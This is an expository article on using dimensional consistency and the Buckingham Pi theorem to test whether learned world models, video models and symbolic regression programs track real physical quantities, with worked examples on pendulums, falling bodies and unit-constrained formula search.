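# Dimensional consistency as a test of whether learned world models track real physical quantities

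## Quantities, units, dimensions and the Buckingham Pi theorem

Dimensional consistency means that the two sides of an equation between physical quantities, and any terms it adds together, must be of the same physical kind. A distance can equal another distance, or a speed multiplied by a time, but not a mass. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) finds what may be the earliest discussion of the idea in Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Engineers still rely on it to catch mistakes in formulas and to plan experiments on scale models. The check works because people chose the metre, the second and the kilogram for convenience, so a relation that holds in nature has to hold in any units.

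Computers can now learn to predict physical events from data without being given the physical laws. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment develops, usually through an internal state. A *latent variable* is a number inside a learned model that no one labelled in training. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, from another model's internal state. Accurate predictions do not establish whether anything inside a world model corresponds to a force or a mass. Dimensional consistency is one way to investigate this, because the numerical values of real forces and masses change in a fixed pattern when the units change, and a variable that represents a force should follow the same pattern.

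### Quantities, units and dimensions

A quantity is a measurable property such as a length, a mass or a force. Sonin (2001), in *The Physical Basis of Dimensional Analysis*, describes measuring as counting how many copies of a unit, a standard sample of the same kind, add up to the thing being measured. A finger has the same length in centimetres and in inches. Only the number changes, becoming n times smaller when the unit is n times larger. Colour is not a quantity in this sense, because blue light added to blue light is still blue, so adding never turns one unit of blue into two.

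The dimension of a quantity describes how its numerical value changes when the units change. Mechanics uses three base dimensions: mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Speed is length divided by time, or LT⁻¹. Force is MLT⁻² and energy is ML²T⁻². We can write each dimension as a vector of its exponents in the order (M, L, T), which gives (0, 1, −1) for speed, (1, 1, −2) for force and (1, 2, −2) for energy. Quantities with the vector (0, 0, 0) are dimensionless. They include pure numbers and angles, since an angle is the ratio of an arc length to a radius.

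Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, set out the arithmetic that goes with these vectors:

- Two quantities have a sum or a difference only if their vectors are equal.
- When quantities multiply, their vectors add. When one divides another, the vectors subtract.
- Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its vector by that power.

The arguments of functions such as sine, exponential and logarithm must therefore be dimensionless. If x were a length, the series for its exponential, 1 + x + x²/2 + …, would add a number, a length and an area. The logarithm has a different problem. Converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies its numerical value by 100, which adds about 4.6 to its natural logarithm, but a change of units should multiply the value of a physical quantity, not add a fixed amount to it.

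A quantity's dimension does not fully identify it. Torque and energy have the same dimension, but ISO's *Quantities and units*, part of the international standard vocabulary of measurement, lists them as different kinds of quantity. A latent variable that scales exactly like an energy could therefore be a torque. Dimensions also depend on convention. In Sonin's example, the British Engineering System uses both the pound-force and the pound-mass as base units, so force has its own dimension and Newton's law becomes F = cma, where c is a constant with units. Physicists who use metres, kilograms and seconds choose the unit of force so that c equals 1.

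### A change of units as a symmetry

If we replace the units of mass, length and time with units λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ times as large, we must divide the numerical value of a quantity with exponents (a, b, c) by λ₁ᵃ λ₂ᵇ λ₃ᶜ. Villar and colleagues give the example of an energy of 2.9 joules. Changing kilograms to grams makes λ₁ = 0.001, and changing metres to centimetres makes λ₂ = 0.01. Energy has exponents (1, 2, −2), so we divide 2.9 by 0.001 × 0.01² and get 2.9 × 10⁷ gram centimetres squared per second squared.

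All the numbers in a problem change together in this way, and three factors fix every one of the changes. A relation is dimensionally consistent if it survives every such joint scaling. For a function f that turns some quantities into others, the condition is

f(rescaled inputs) = rescaled f(inputs).

A function might take a mass, a length and an acceleration as inputs and return a time and an energy. If the unit of time becomes five times smaller, the numbers for mass and length stay the same, while the number for acceleration falls to 1/25 of its original value. A dimensionally consistent function must then return a number for time that is five times larger and a number for energy that is 25 times smaller. Villar and colleagues call this property units equivariance, and designers can build it into a neural network.

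When the units change, the logarithm of each number shifts by a fixed amount, −(a log λ₁ + b log λ₂ + c log λ₃), so the whole list of logarithms moves in a straight line. *The Algebra of Units* (Valorani, 2026) describes the directions of these shifts as redundant, since moving along them changes the description but not the physics. The physical content is whatever stays the same under these shifts.

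### The theorem

The Buckingham Pi theorem states that any dimensionally consistent relation among p quantities is equivalent to a relation among p − r dimensionless groups. These groups are products of powers of the quantities in which all units cancel, so their values don't depend on the choice of units. The number r is the rank of the dimensional matrix, which has each quantity's dimension vector as a column and one row for each base dimension. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns.

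The proof starts by taking the logarithm of a product of powers of the quantities, which gives a weighted sum of their logarithms with the exponents as weights. The product is dimensionless exactly when the dimensional matrix multiplied by the vector of exponents gives zero. The exponent vectors that satisfy this condition form the null space of the matrix, which has dimension p − r, so there are p − r independent dimensionless groups. Changing units shifts the logarithms of the quantities along the remaining r directions. A relation that holds in all units cannot depend on position along those directions, so it can depend only on the dimensionless groups.

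The rank r can be smaller than the number of base dimensions. For example, three speeds involve both length and time, but their columns are identical, so the rank is 1 and the two remaining groups are the ratios of two of the speeds to the third.

*On Buckingham's Π-Theorem* (2019) gives a form of the theorem for predicting one quantity from others. In this form, the output equals a product of powers of the inputs that has the output's dimension, multiplied by some function of the inputs' dimensionless groups. If the inputs form no dimensionless groups, that function is a constant. For example, if the only inputs are a length, an acceleration and a mass, a time must equal a constant multiplied by the square root of length over acceleration, and only the constant has to be measured.

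The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards who published it in 1914 and used the letter Π for the dimensionless groups. Course notes from MIT trace the method to Lord Rayleigh in 1877 and mention independent versions by Vaschy in 1892 and Riabouchinsky in 1911.

### The pendulum

A weight of mass m hangs from a light string of length ℓ. Someone pulls it aside to an angle θ and lets go, and it swings with period τ under gravitational acceleration g. How does τ depend on m, ℓ, θ and g?

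There are five quantities, so p = 5. Their dimension vectors are the columns of this matrix:

| | τ (period) | ℓ (length) | g (gravity) | m (mass) | θ (angle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for τ, ℓ and m are independent of one another, so the rank is 3, and the theorem promises 5 − 3 = 2 groups. To find them, let the exponents of τ, ℓ, g, m and θ be a, b, c, d and e. Each row of the matrix gives one equation:

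- mass: d = 0
- length: b + c = 0
- time: a − 2c = 0

The exponents c and e are free. Setting c = 1 and e = 0 gives (2, −1, 1, 0, 0), which is the group gτ²/ℓ. Setting c = 0 and e = 1 gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which is the angle θ itself. Every other dimensionless combination is a product of powers of these two. The law of the pendulum must therefore fix gτ²/ℓ once θ is given, and solving for the period yields

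τ = f(θ) √(ℓ/g),

the result that Hanche-Olsen (2004) reaches directly from the units. A pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and nobody had to solve an equation of motion to find that out.

Mass drops out because no other quantity on the list has M in its dimension, so nothing could cancel the mass in a dimensionless group. This conclusion depends on which quantities we list. If the air is dense enough to affect the pendulum, we must add its density ρ, and mass can then appear in the dimensionless group m/(ρℓ³). Mass also returns if we list the bob's weight, a force, instead of g. We can use g alone because experiments show that heavy and light bodies fall with the same acceleration in a vacuum.

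### What the theorem leaves open

Dimensional analysis does not determine the function f. It is close to 2π for small swings and about 18 percent larger for a release angle of 90 degrees, but finding these values requires the equation of motion or measurements of the period. A model could therefore correctly predict that the period grows as the square root of length and still have f wrong at every angle.

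The theorem also doesn't determine which groups matter. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with numerical tools to search data for the groups that carry the most information about an outcome. In one case, pressure drives an electrically conducting fluid through a square duct across a magnetic field. The problem has six input quantities and a dimensional matrix of rank 4, which allows two groups. In 483 simulated flows, one group predicted the fluid's speed almost as well as two, and the exponents of the magnetic field and the electrical resistance in that group were 0.005 and 0.003. The search then discarded both quantities. The magnetic field hardly affected the flow over the simulated range, which dimensional analysis could not have revealed, since a group containing the field is also admissible. The field could still matter at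 strengths above that range.

The theorem does not single out one set of dimensionless groups, because the null space has infinitely many bases. For the pendulum, θ and θgτ²/ℓ serve as well in principle as θ and gτ²/ℓ. Valorani gives an engineering example, a compressor with five quantities and three groups. The usual choice includes the head coefficient (a measure of the pressure rise) and the Mach number (here the speed scale of the rotor over the speed of sound). Multiplying the head coefficient by the square of the Mach number gives another valid group, which an engineer could use in place of the head coefficient without losing anything. Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi*, regard this lack of a unique answer as the theorem's main shortcoming. It also makes trained models harder to inspect. A network that has found the right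 dimensionless description need not represent it in the textbook's coordinates, so a search for the textbook group alone could miss it.

This analysis assumes that the list of quantities is complete. Someone who has only swung pendulums in one town might leave out g. The remaining four quantities (period, length, mass and angle) then form only one dimensionless group, θ, because no combination of length, mass and angle has the dimension of time. The formula for the period therefore needs a constant with units. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the measurement vocabulary, writes the pendulum law this way, with gravity included in the constant.

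### Passive and active rescaling

"Rescaling" can mean two things. Passive rescaling describes the same system in other units, while active rescaling replaces the system with one that is physically larger, slower or heavier. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for symmetries in general in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*. A passive symmetry is exact and needs no experiment because it comes from a choice the investigator made, whereas an active symmetry is a regularity in the world that an experiment could refute.

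Bolster and colleagues give an example that shows both. A submarine 110 metres long moves through water at 10 metres per second. The flow around it is governed by the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the kinematic viscosity of the fluid (its resistance to shearing, relative to its density). Here the Reynolds number is about 1.13 billion. Converting everything to feet changes the length to 361 and the speed to 32.8, and increases the number for the viscosity by a factor of nearly 11. This is passive rescaling, so the Reynolds number must still be 1.13 billion.

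A model 6 metres long, towed through water at half the submarine's speed, has a Reynolds number of about 30 million, a 36th of the original, so the flow around it is a poor guide to turbulence around the real hull. To restore the number in the same water, the model would have to move at about 180 metres per second. In a wind tunnel, air at half the speed of sound brings the model to about 70 million, still far too low. Engineers at NASA's National Transonic Facility reached about a billion by cooling the gas and raising its pressure, which lowers its kinematic viscosity. An engineer can carry a measurement over from the small body to the large one only if the dimensionless groups agree and the list of groups is right. Near the speed of sound, for example, the air compresses and the Mach number also matters, so equal Reynolds numbers no longer suffice.

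The two kinds of rescaling, changing the units and changing the system itself, would give the same numbers if one could change every relevant physical quantity by the factor its dimension requires. In practice, some quantity always stays fixed. An engineer can shrink the hull, but the viscosity of the water in the towing tank stays the same, whereas a change of units would have changed its numerical value too. The effect of doubling all lengths therefore depends on what happens to viscosity, gravity and time.

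## How a dimensional check is applied to a learned model

A trained network is a function from numbers to numbers, so the condition from the last section applies to it. Rescaling the inputs must rescale the output as the dimensions require. How to test this depends on the kind of model. Some learning methods produce an explicit formula, whose units a tester can check on paper. Most networks produce no formula, but a tester can feed them rescaled numbers and see whether the output rescales correctly. A video generator returns only pictures, with no reliable scale or clock, so a tester has to compare two objects within the same video.

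### Checking the units of a formula

A dimensional check needs a formula, the dimension of each variable and a rule about which dimensions the constants may have. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure for symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits data rather than only for the coefficients of a given formula. A program arranges the formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operations at the other nodes. Starting from the leaves, it computes the dimension of each intermediate result. Adding a speed to a distance, or taking the sine of a time, gives a result with no valid dimension. A formula passes if every node has a valid dimension and the dimension of the final result matches that of the quantity to be predicted.

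If the formula only approximates a network, it can pass while the network fails. The check can also reject true relations. Bridgman (1922), in *Dimensional Analysis*, considers a body that falls from rest. After time t it has speed v = gt and has fallen a distance s = ½gt². Adding these equations gives

v + s = gt + ½gt²,

which adds a speed to a distance but is true in every system of units, because each of the two original equations is.

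A model could learn such a mixture whenever its training data obey more than one relation. For example, a network that must predict v from s, g and t could learn v = gt + ½gt² − s, which is exact for every body dropped from rest. The unit check rejects this formula. Rescaling the inputs doesn't expose it, because the last two terms cancel in any units. They stop cancelling only when the body has an initial velocity.

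### Rescaling the inputs

The tester needs to know the dimension of every input and output, but doesn't need to look inside the model. The tester picks a new size for each base unit, converts all the inputs to the new units and runs the model again. The model passes if, for every choice of units, the new output matches the original output converted to those units.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (Tan, Feng et al., 2026) applies the test to models that answer written questions about videos. Each question supplies a real-world reference, such as the diameter of a ball, and asks for a size, distance, speed or acceleration. The researchers multiply the reference by a factor α and plot the logarithm of the model's answer against the logarithm of α. The slope of this line, called the response slope, should be 1 because the correct answer is proportional to α,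 and it is 0 for a model that ignores the reference.

Villar and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that predict the motion of two weights connected by springs. They multiplied every input whose units include kilograms (the masses, spring constants and momenta) by a common factor between 3 and 7. The average relative error of an ordinary network rose from 0.0055 to 0.37, while that of a network with only dimensionless inputs rose from 0.0061 to 0.0089. This smaller rise came from the error measure, which combined positions with momenta and so depended on the units. The training masses all lay between 1 and 2, so every rescaled mass was outside the training range. The ordinary network's failure could therefore have come from a wrong response to units, poor extrapolation, or both. Smaller factors or a wider range of training data would help to separate these causes.

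The tester must also rescale all the lengths in a question together. Some of Tan and colleagues' questions give both an object's size and its distance from the camera. If the tester increases only the size, the numbers no longer fit the video and the question has no correct answer.

### Comparing two objects

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, study gravity in generated videos. A ball dropped from height h lands after a time t given by h = ½gt², but a tester can measure only the height in pixels, p, and the time in frames, n. If a metre covers a pixels and a second lasts b frames, then

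p = (ga/2b²) n².

A tester cannot determine g from one falling ball, because the video's length and time scales are unknown. A ball that appears to fall at a quarter of Earth's gravity might be falling normally in a video played at half speed, or in a scene four times larger than the tester assumed.

The factor in brackets is the same for two balls in the same video, so dividing one equation by the other removes it and leaves n₁²/n₂² = p₁/p₂. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used identical balls at the same distance from the camera so that perspective would affect both equally. The model passes if the measured ratios agree, and most of the generators failed.

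The comparison cannot detect an error that both balls share. A video passes if it shows the Moon's gravity or any other constant acceleration. The tester must also know beforehand that height should grow as the square of time, and this doesn't hold if a ball starts with a push or encounters substantial air resistance.

### A network trained on falls on Earth

Suppose a network learns from drops on Earth, with the height in metres as its only input and the time in seconds as its output. Without air resistance, the time is √(2h/g). Since g is 9.81 metres per second squared, this becomes

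t = 0.4515 √h.

Suppose the network has learned this relation perfectly, and a tester then converts the heights to feet. The duration of a fall does not depend on the unit of length, so the network's answers should stay the same, but they come out 1.81 times as long.

| Drop | Number fed in | Network's output | True time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres, given in metres | 10 | 1.43 s | 1.43 s |
| 10 metres, given in feet | 32.81 | 2.59 s | 1.43 s |
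| 32.81 metres, given in metres | 32.81 | 2.59 s | 2.59 s |

The network receives only the number 32.81, which could stand for feet or metres. Its output is correct for metres and varies with height exactly as the fall time of a real body does. The test fails because g never varied in training, so its value became part of the coefficient. That coefficient, 0.4515, is √(2/g) in seconds per square root of a metre. The tester converted the height to feet but did not convert the coefficient, which would be 0.2493 in seconds per square root of a foot.

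The same network would pass a ratio test. If one ball starts four times as high as another, the network predicts that it will take twice as long to fall, whether the heights are in metres or feet.

The error also helps identify the missing constant. The error is a factor of 1.81 at every height, which is the square root of 3.28, the number of feet in a metre, so the constant must contain length to the power −½. If the tester asks for minutes instead of seconds, the correct number becomes 60 times smaller while the network's output stays the same, so the constant also contains time to the power 1. The resulting dimension, L^(−1/2)T, is that of an acceleration to the power −½, which suggests g. If the error factor varied with height, a single multiplying constant could not explain it.

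The tester can now add g as an input. This makes no difference if all the training drops still take place on Earth, because g is always 9.81 and the network can't learn its effect from the data. If the training data include drops under other gravities, the network can learn t = 1.414 √(h/g). In feet, the inputs for the 10-metre drop are h = 32.81 and g = 32.19, and the output is the correct 1.43 seconds.

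A designer could instead force the network to be dimensionally consistent. The network could then only predict a fall time equal to a dimensionless constant times √(h/g), and drops on Earth would be enough to find that constant. It would pass the same test, but the designer would have supplied the scaling.

### Hidden dimensional constants

The numerical value of a dimensional constant, such as g in this example, depends on the choice of units. People have long overlooked such constants. Rayleigh (1915), in *The Principle of Similitude*, complained that g was missing from treatments of problems that depend on gravity and prominent in treatments of problems that do not.

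Sometimes the units show that a constant is missing, as they did for the pendulum without g. Bridgman's example is two bodies orbiting each other. No combination of their masses and separation has the units of a period unless it includes the gravitational constant G. Bridgman worries about cases in which a constant is missing but the units don't show it.

In one of these cases, Villar and colleagues tried to predict the intensity of the light given off by a hot body from the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which relates temperature to energy. The only formula with the right dimension is a pure number multiplied by ckT/λ⁴. It fits the data at long wavelengths but fails at short ones because Planck's constant is missing. The poor fit shows that something is missing, which the unit check could not do because the formula passes it. In a later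 experiment, Villar and colleagues let a dimensionally consistent network add one constant and learn its units and value from the data. The network found a constant with the same units as ck/h², where h is Planck's constant, and within a factor of two of its value. It also predicted the intensity better than an ordinary network.

Hidden constants also affect how to interpret tests on video. When Tan and colleagues multiply all the supplied lengths by 20 but leave the video and its timing unchanged, every acceleration in the video, including gravity, becomes 20 times larger. A model that assumes objects fall at 9.81 metres per second squared would fail this test, even though that assumption is correct on Earth.

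### How standardisation can make the test trivial

Designers usually standardise a network's inputs by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its spread. If the tester calculates the mean and spread separately for each dataset, changing the units doesn't change what the network receives. Converting metres to feet multiplies the heights, their mean and their spread by 3.28, and the factor cancels. Heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in either unit, so even a network with random weights would pass the check.

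*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation inside neural networks. If an operation N divides a list of numbers x by the list's overall size, then N(cx) = N(x) for any positive c. The operation removes the list's magnitude along with its unit.

Active rescaling can show whether that loss of scale matters. Suppose a network was trained on drops of 1, 2 and 3 metres and uses the mean and spread of the training times to convert its output back to seconds. The tester drops balls from 2, 4 and 6 metres. After standardisation by their own mean and spread, these heights are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the network predicts 0.45, 0.64 and 0.78 seconds. The real falls take 0.64, 0.90 and 1.11 seconds. The predictions are too short because doubling the heights gives the network the same inputs as recording the original heights in a unit half as long,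 which would not change the fall times.

The test becomes informative again if the tester normalizes all later data with the training set's mean and spread, because the network then receives different numbers for the converted heights than for the originals.

Standardising inputs of different dimensions with a single mean and spread is a problem because both values depend on the choice of units. Villar and colleagues suggest choosing one length scale L and one time scale T for the whole dataset, then dividing lengths by L, accelerations by L/T² and so on. This makes the inputs dimensionless while preserving the physical relations among them.

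### Whether fitted constants may carry units

The formula t = 0.4515 √h, where t is the time an object takes to fall from rest through a height h, is dimensionally inconsistent if 0.4515 is a pure number, but consistent if it has units of seconds per square root of a metre. A lenient check allows fitted constants to have units, while a strict check treats them all as pure numbers and requires the investigator to supply constants such as g as inputs.

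Bridgman shows that without further limits, the lenient reading allows everything. He imagines Galileo measuring falls in yards and minutes and finding that distance equals a constant times the square of time. Someone in another country using other units finds the same law with a different constant. Galileo can predict that halving the unit of length doubles the constant and that tripling the unit of time multiplies it by nine. The constant therefore has the dimension LT⁻², and the law holds in all units.

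Any equation that fits measurements in one system of units can be made dimensionally consistent by multiplying each measured quantity by a constant that has the reciprocal dimension and equals 1 in the original units. Bridgman applies this method to a formula for the tide, 5 sin(0.5066t), with height in feet and time in hours. The formula becomes consistent once 5 stands for 5 feet and 0.5066 for 0.5066 per hour. A tester could do the same to any trained network, even one that represents the physics badly.

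*Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2020) illustrates the problem with two formulas for the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

- F = h₁m₁m₂/r²
- F = h₂m₁/m₂ + h₃m₂r

The first is Newton's law and the second is wrong. Both are dimensionally consistent if h₁ has the units of G, h₂ has units of force and h₃ has the dimension T⁻². The paper concludes that dimensional analysis "conveys essentially no information" if every term may have its own constant with units.

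Current programs differ in whether constants may have units. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* uses the strict rule, which treats all constants as dimensionless. The 2020 paper and *AI Descartes* (2021), which combines data with background theory, let the user choose. *Recent advances in the SISSO method and their implementation* (2023) describes a program that mixes the two approaches. It checks the units inside each expression, but its final model is a weighted sum of expressions whose weights may have any units, so a speed and a distance can appear in the same sum. A report that a formula "has consistent units" means little unless it also states the rule for constants.

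The strict reading excludes a correct law if nobody has supplied the right constant. Bridgman instead allows dimensional constants but keeps their number small. In the Buckingham Pi theorem, constants count as quantities, so each added constant can create another dimensionless group. For a falling body, the quantities are the time t and the height h, and the base dimensions are length and time. With g as the only constant, there is one group, and the law is fixed except for a pure number. If we add a second constant, a length ℓ, there are two groups and the law becomes t = √(h/g) F(h/ℓ). Since F can be any function, any curve of time against height now passes the check.

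A constant is also more credible if it appears in several phenomena. Bridgman associates mastering a field with finding a small set of constants that covers all of it. The coefficient 0.4515 for falling bodies gives g = 2/0.4515² = 9.81. A separate fit to small pendulum swings on Earth gives a period of 2.006 √ℓ, where ℓ is now the pendulum's length in metres, and 4π²/2.006² is also 9.81. We would have no reason to expect such agreement from an arbitrary constant added to rescue a formula.

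### How many base dimensions to use

The strength of a dimensional check also depends on the number of base dimensions, as an exchange between Rayleigh and Dimitri Riabouchinsky in *Nature* in 1915 showed. Rayleigh considered a warm body in a stream of cooler liquid. The rate of heat loss depends on the body's size, the speed of the stream, the temperature difference, and the liquid's heat capacity and thermal conductivity. Rayleigh treated heat, temperature, length and time as four independent dimensions. The six quantities then form two dimensionless groups, so doubling the speed has the same effect as doubling the heat capacity.

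Riabouchinsky objected that temperature is the average energy of molecules, so only three of the dimensions are independent. This gives three dimensionless groups, and the conclusion about speed and heat capacity no longer follows. Rayleigh replied that it would be a paradox if knowing more about heat made the analysis weaker, and that the usual equations of heat conduction treat heat and temperature as separate things.

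Bridgman found the reply unsatisfying and traced the difference to a dimensional constant. Measuring temperature as energy hides the constant that converts one into the other. The flow of heat through the liquid does not depend on that conversion, so the investigator can treat temperature as a separate base dimension and leave the constant out. Bridgman generally advised using as many base dimensions as possible without having to add constants to connect them.

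For a learned model, each extra base dimension provides another rescaling to test. A network that predicts heat loss should give the same answer when the tester changes the unit of temperature alone and converts the heat capacity and conductivity to match. Similarly, in a model of vegetation in dry regions, Villar and colleagues treat litres of water and metres along the ground as independent units, even though 1,000 litres make a cubic metre, because nothing in the model converts one into the other. If depth affected how far the water spread, the conversion would matter and a correct model could fail the extra test.

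## Symbolic regression that uses units

Symbolic regression can also use the unit check to guide its search for a formula. A program that skips formulas with inconsistent units has far fewer to try. But every formula it returns will then pass the check, so passing is no longer evidence that the formula is right.

### Expression trees and the size of the search

The expression tree for v₀ + x/t has + at the top, with v₀ on its left branch and / on its right, and x and t below the /. Listing each node before its branches, from left to right, gives the sequence + v₀ / x t. This sequence needs no brackets, so a program can build a formula one symbol at a time.

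*Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) estimates that a search for formulas 35 symbols long, with 15 symbols to choose from, would cover about 1.5 × 10⁴¹ sequences. No computer could test them all, and the program must also fit the constants in each candidate. Requiring the right units rules out most candidates in a small example where the target is a speed and the available symbols are +, /, cos, a speed v₀, a length x and a time t. With a limit of five symbols, there are 268 formulas, of which only six have the right units.

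The usual test set for symbolic regression has about 120 equations, most of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Bruneton (2025), in *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints*, uses 117 of them and notes that in 26 the units determine everything except a constant factor. These are the equations whose inputs form no dimensionless group. A program could therefore score 22 percent on this test with only dimensional analysis and one fitted number per equation.

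### Making the data dimensionless first

AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, starts by combining the variables into dimensionless groups. One of its test cases is Newton's law of gravity for two bodies at positions (x₁, y₁, z₁) and (x₂, y₂, z₂):

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

This law has nine inputs. Dividing the force by Gm₁²/x₁², the second mass by the first, and the other five coordinates by x₁ leaves six:

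Fx₁²/(Gm₁²) = (m₂/m₁) / [(x₂/x₁ − 1)² + (y₂/x₁ − y₁/x₁)² + (z₂/x₁ − z₁/x₁)²].

When the program converts any formula in the new variables back to the original ones, the result is dimensionally consistent. AI Feynman also tries to split the problem. For example, it tests whether a function of two variables is the sum of two functions of one variable each, which it could then find separately.

If the dimensionless search fails, the program returns to the original variables and no longer enforces units. Tenachi and colleagues show one resulting formula for kinetic energy, K = arcsin(0.169 e^(−3.142m + w)), where m is a mass and w a speed. When version 2.0 of the program doesn't find the exact formula, its answers average 147 symbols and 18 fitted constants.

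### Genetic programs that penalise, repair or forbid

Many symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, scores each one against the data, and produces new ones by altering random nodes or swapping branches between formula trees. Durasevic, Jakobovic and colleagues (2020), in *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Dimensionally-Aware Genetic Programming Featuring Feynman Equations*, credit Keijzer and Babovic with introducing a version of genetic programming that accounts for units. Later programs differ in how they treat a formula whose units are wrong.

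A search can keep a formula with inconsistent or wrong units but lower its score. PySR, an open-source genetic program that researchers also run on the outputs of trained networks, does this by adding a penalty to the prediction error, according to *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation* (Reissmann, Fang and colleagues, 2024). In their own genetic program, Reissmann and colleagues tested penalties that grew with the distance between the formula's dimension vector and the correct one. The penalty was infinite if the formula added quantities with different dimensions, since such a formula has no dimension to compare. The penalties produced simpler formulas that fitted worse. On equations of medium difficulty without noise, the median R² (the share of the variation that a formula explains) fell from 0.87 without a penalty to 0.74 with the strongest one.

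Penalties are hard to set because their effect depends on the size of the prediction error. Reissmann and colleagues found that penalties did the most harm when they were similar in size to the error. The mean squared error also depends on the units of the target. Converting a target length from metres to centimetres multiplies this error by 10,000 but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same penalty setting can dominate the search in one system of units and hardly matter in another.

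Reissmann and colleagues also tried discarding every inconsistent formula, which cut the rate of exact recovery by 89 percent. Some runs began with no consistent formulas and never progressed. In others, the few consistent formulas were too similar for the search to make much progress.

Reissmann and colleagues' own method, semantic backpropagation, repairs formulas instead. Suppose the target is the centre of gravity of two masses, which is a length. A candidate formula divides a mass times a length by the sum of a mass and a pure number. The program starts at the top of the formula's tree and works down. The result must be a length and the numerator is a mass times a length, so the denominator must be a mass. Both terms of the sum must then be masses, so the program replaces the pure number with a mass from a library of small expressions sorted by dimension. A repair can fail, for instance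 if the library has no suitable replacement. The method raised the average rate of exact recovery from 30.3 to 44.3 percent.

Durasevic and colleagues avoid generating inconsistent formulas. Their search starts from products of powers of the inputs that have the target's dimension, then makes only changes that preserve it, such as replacing a branch with another of the same dimension. Where the search succeeded, it usually needed far fewer attempts than ordinary genetic programming, but it did not solve more problems. On 39 additional equations, it found 28 and the ordinary program found 29. The comparison does not isolate the effect of units, because the unit-aware search was also greedier and had fewer operations available. It also added a fitted constant to every formula. That constant must have the target's units, so the search's rule for constants was partly lenient.

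### PhySO: forbidding symbols during generation

Tenachi and colleagues' program, PhySO, applies the unit rules while it builds a formula. A recurrent neural network (a network that processes a sequence one step at a time) gives each available symbol a probability of coming next. PhySO sets this probability to zero for every symbol that would break the unit rules, then draws the next symbol at random from the rest.

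To do this, it must work out which units an empty slot requires. Suppose again that the target is a speed and the program is building v₀ + x/□, where □ is a slot it has yet to fill. With exponents in the order (M, L, T), the steps are:

1. The top node must be a speed, (0, 1, −1). The program draws +.
2. Both terms of a sum have the same dimension as the sum, so the first term must be a speed. The program draws v₀.
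3. The other term must match v₀. The program draws /.
4. The numerator can have any dimension, because the denominator can compensate for it. The program leaves the requirement free and draws x, a length, (0, 1, 0).
5. The denominator must have the numerator's dimension minus that of the whole fraction: (0, 1, 0) − (0, 1, −1) = (0, 0, 1). It must be a time.

At the last step, the program rules out v₀ and x, which are not times, and cos, whose result is always dimensionless. It keeps t, as well as + and /, because a sum or a quotient can still be a time. If the network had given t a probability of 0.2, + and / 0.1 each, and the forbidden symbols 0.6 in total, the program would draw t with probability 0.5 and + and / with probability 0.25 each. If the expression were limited to five symbols, only t would fit.

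The first factor of a product is free for the same reason the numerator is. If the program puts a sum in a free slot, the first term is free too. Once that term is complete, the program computes its dimension and requires the second term to have the same one.

The network receives the required units as an input, along with the neighbouring symbols and their units, so it can learn which symbols suit each requirement. In each round the program generates 10,000 formulas, fits their constants and gives each a reward of 1/(1 + e), where e is the typical prediction error divided by the spread of the target values, so a perfect fit scores 1. The program then adjusts the network to make the choices behind the best 5 percent of formulas more likely. It ignores the rest instead of penalising them, because the goal is to find one excellent formula, not a good average.

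PhySO's rule for constants lies between the strict and lenient rules of the last section. The user lists the constants a formula may contain, with their units, and the program fits their values. If the units are unknown, Tenachi and colleagues suggest supplying one constant for each variable, with the same units as that variable. In a test on the terminal velocity of a falling body, the program combined a constant speed and a constant area into an acceleration that the formula needed but nobody had supplied.

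### How much the units contributed to PhySO's results

Tenachi and colleagues compared PhySO with 17 other methods on the set of 120 equations, excluding four under the benchmark's rules. The set has known flaws, such as treating constants of nature as inputs that vary. Each run could try up to a million formulas. A formula counted as an exact recovery if it differed from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor.

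Without noise, PhySO recovered 58.5 percent of the equations. Deep Symbolic Regression, a similar method that does not use units, recovered about 42 percent, but it tried at most half as many formulas, and a small part of its score came from other equations. AI Feynman 2.0 recovered slightly fewer equations than PhySO, and uDSR, which combines five search techniques but does not use units, recovered more. With 10 percent noise, PhySO still recovered more than 53 percent, while uDSR fell to 10.7 percent and AI Feynman 2.0 to 0.7 percent.

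Noise does not change a measurement's units, which may be one reason PhySO is stable under noise. But AI Feynman and uDSR also rely on tests for splitting a problem into parts, and Tenachi and colleagues note that noise easily disrupts these tests. The gap under noise therefore does not measure how much units contribute.

An ablation, in which the researchers switch off parts of a system to see what each contributes, gives better evidence. Tenachi and colleagues ran each version five times on six formulas from physics and astronomy, without noise:

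| Forbids symbols with wrong units | Network receives units | How symbols are chosen | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | trained network | 100% |
| yes | no | trained network | 63% |
| no | yes | trained network | 47% |
| no | no | trained network | 37% |
| yes | – | at random | 37% |
| no | – | at random | 23% |

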